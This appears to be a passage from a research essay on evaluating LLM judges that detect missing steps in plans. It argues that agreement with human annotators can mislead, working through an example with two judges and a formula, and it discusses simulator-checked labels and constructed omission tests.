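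Research on how people handle such advice is mixed, and the available experiments don't use plans. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts recognised 51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives, and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They changed their own ratings only 17% of the time when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong. If people reviewing plans responded the same way, correct suggestions about missing steps would help them little, and false ones would do little harm.

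*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found more over-reliance. Specialists marking brief awakenings in sleep recordings sometimes accepted the AI's false positives, and with its help they typically identified individual awakenings no better than the AI did alone. They often counted awakenings more accurately than the AI when they used it as a quality-control step. This gives some support to having annotators reach a verdict on a plan before they see an AI judge's suggestions, but an experiment on plans would have to compare the two orders.

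### How agreement with people can mislead

Researchers usually test an LLM judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. This is a poor test of whether the judge can find missing steps that people overlook, because its agreement score drops whenever it finds one.

A study of errors in ordinary text shows how far correct judgements can differ from people's. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had models and people mark errors in texts such as weather forecasts, and propaganda techniques in news articles. The researchers checked 216 of the models' marks by hand and found 49.5% correct. Those correct marks overlapped with people's by only 24%, or 51% if the type of error didn't have to match. Scoring the models against people's marks would therefore have counted many correct marks as mistakes.

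The people's marks were no more reliable. Kasner and colleagues checked 108 marks from crowd workers who had passed a qualification test and found that 45.3% were correct. They also point out that marking passages is a poor way to record omissions, so their results show that human labels are weak in general, but not how often people overlook missing steps.

Suppose 60 of 100 plans are sound and 40 lack a necessary step. People approve all the sound plans, reject 24 of the faulty ones and approve the other 16 because they overlook the missing step. Two AI judges also approve all the sound plans. Judge A rejects 20 of the 24 plans that people rejected and no others. Judge B rejects all 24, plus 12 of the 16 that people wrongly approved.

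| | Faulty plans caught | Correct verdicts | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 20 of 40 | 80% | 96% |
| Judge B | 36 of 40 | 96% | 88% |

Judge B finds almost twice as many faulty plans as Judge A, but a researcher who chose the judge that agreed with people more often would pick Judge A. A perfect judge would agree with people even less often than Judge B does, on 84% of the plans.

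In general, let $e$ be the share of plans on which people are wrong, $a$ the share on which the judge is wrong, and $b$ the share on which both are wrong. For yes-or-no verdicts,

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - a - e + 2b.$$

An AI judge agrees more often with human annotators when it makes the same mistakes they do. If a researcher rewrites the judge's prompt or trains the judge until agreement improves, the judge may have become more accurate, or it may have learned to overlook the same missing steps as the annotators.

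In *StepBench*, Rahmani and colleagues looked for critical failures in plans, as *How2Everything* did, and found that GPT-5 agreed with the majority of three people on 85.5% of 200 plans. A perfect judge would have got the same score if the majority had been wrong on 14.5% of them. The researchers then trained a smaller judge on GPT-5's verdicts, and it agreed with the people on 82.5%. The small drop suggests that the training worked, but it can't show whether either judge finds omissions that the three people missed.

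Agreement with people is still useful for detecting a bad judge. A judge that agrees with them on only 55% of plans is unlikely to have found omissions they missed in all the others. Agreement is most misleading when judges are about as good as the annotators, because further improvement can then lower the judges' agreement scores.

### Labels that don't depend on noticing the gap

A simulator that checks the goal, or a formal plan checker, gives labels that don't depend on an annotator noticing a missing step. But in La Malfa and colleagues' system, a language model writes the formal rules. If the model left out the rule that the fridge must be open, the checker would accept the four-step milk plan. So the rules need to come from the simulator itself or from someone who has tested them.

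Deliberately removing steps from a plan also creates a test with a known answer, although the removal needs checking. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Removals from plans are easier to check because a simulator can confirm that the shortened plan fails.

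A judge's results on such tests may not carry over to real omissions. With the same settings, the two listing methods flagged 3% and 6% of the complete notes in the constructed test, but 22% and 44% of the real notes in which nobody had verified a fault. Some of those real notes probably had omissions, but the difference is large enough that researchers should reset a judge's threshold on real plans before using the judge.

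The judging can become circular again if similar models write the answer key and judge the results, since they may miss the same facts. Fox and colleagues acknowledge this objection to their listing method, but a separately written version that used a different model to list the facts did about equally well. A doctor who didn't know which judge had given which verdict also sided with the listing method in all ten disagreements they reviewed. However, the doctor was one of the paper's authors, and ten cases is a small sample.

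Experts can review disagreements about plans in this way too, and it takes little of their time because they look only at the plans on which the annotators and the judge differ. In the example above, they would look at 12 plans for Judge B and find that the judge was right about every one. They would not see the four faulty plans that both the judge and the annotators approved. To find those, researchers would also have to run the approved plans.
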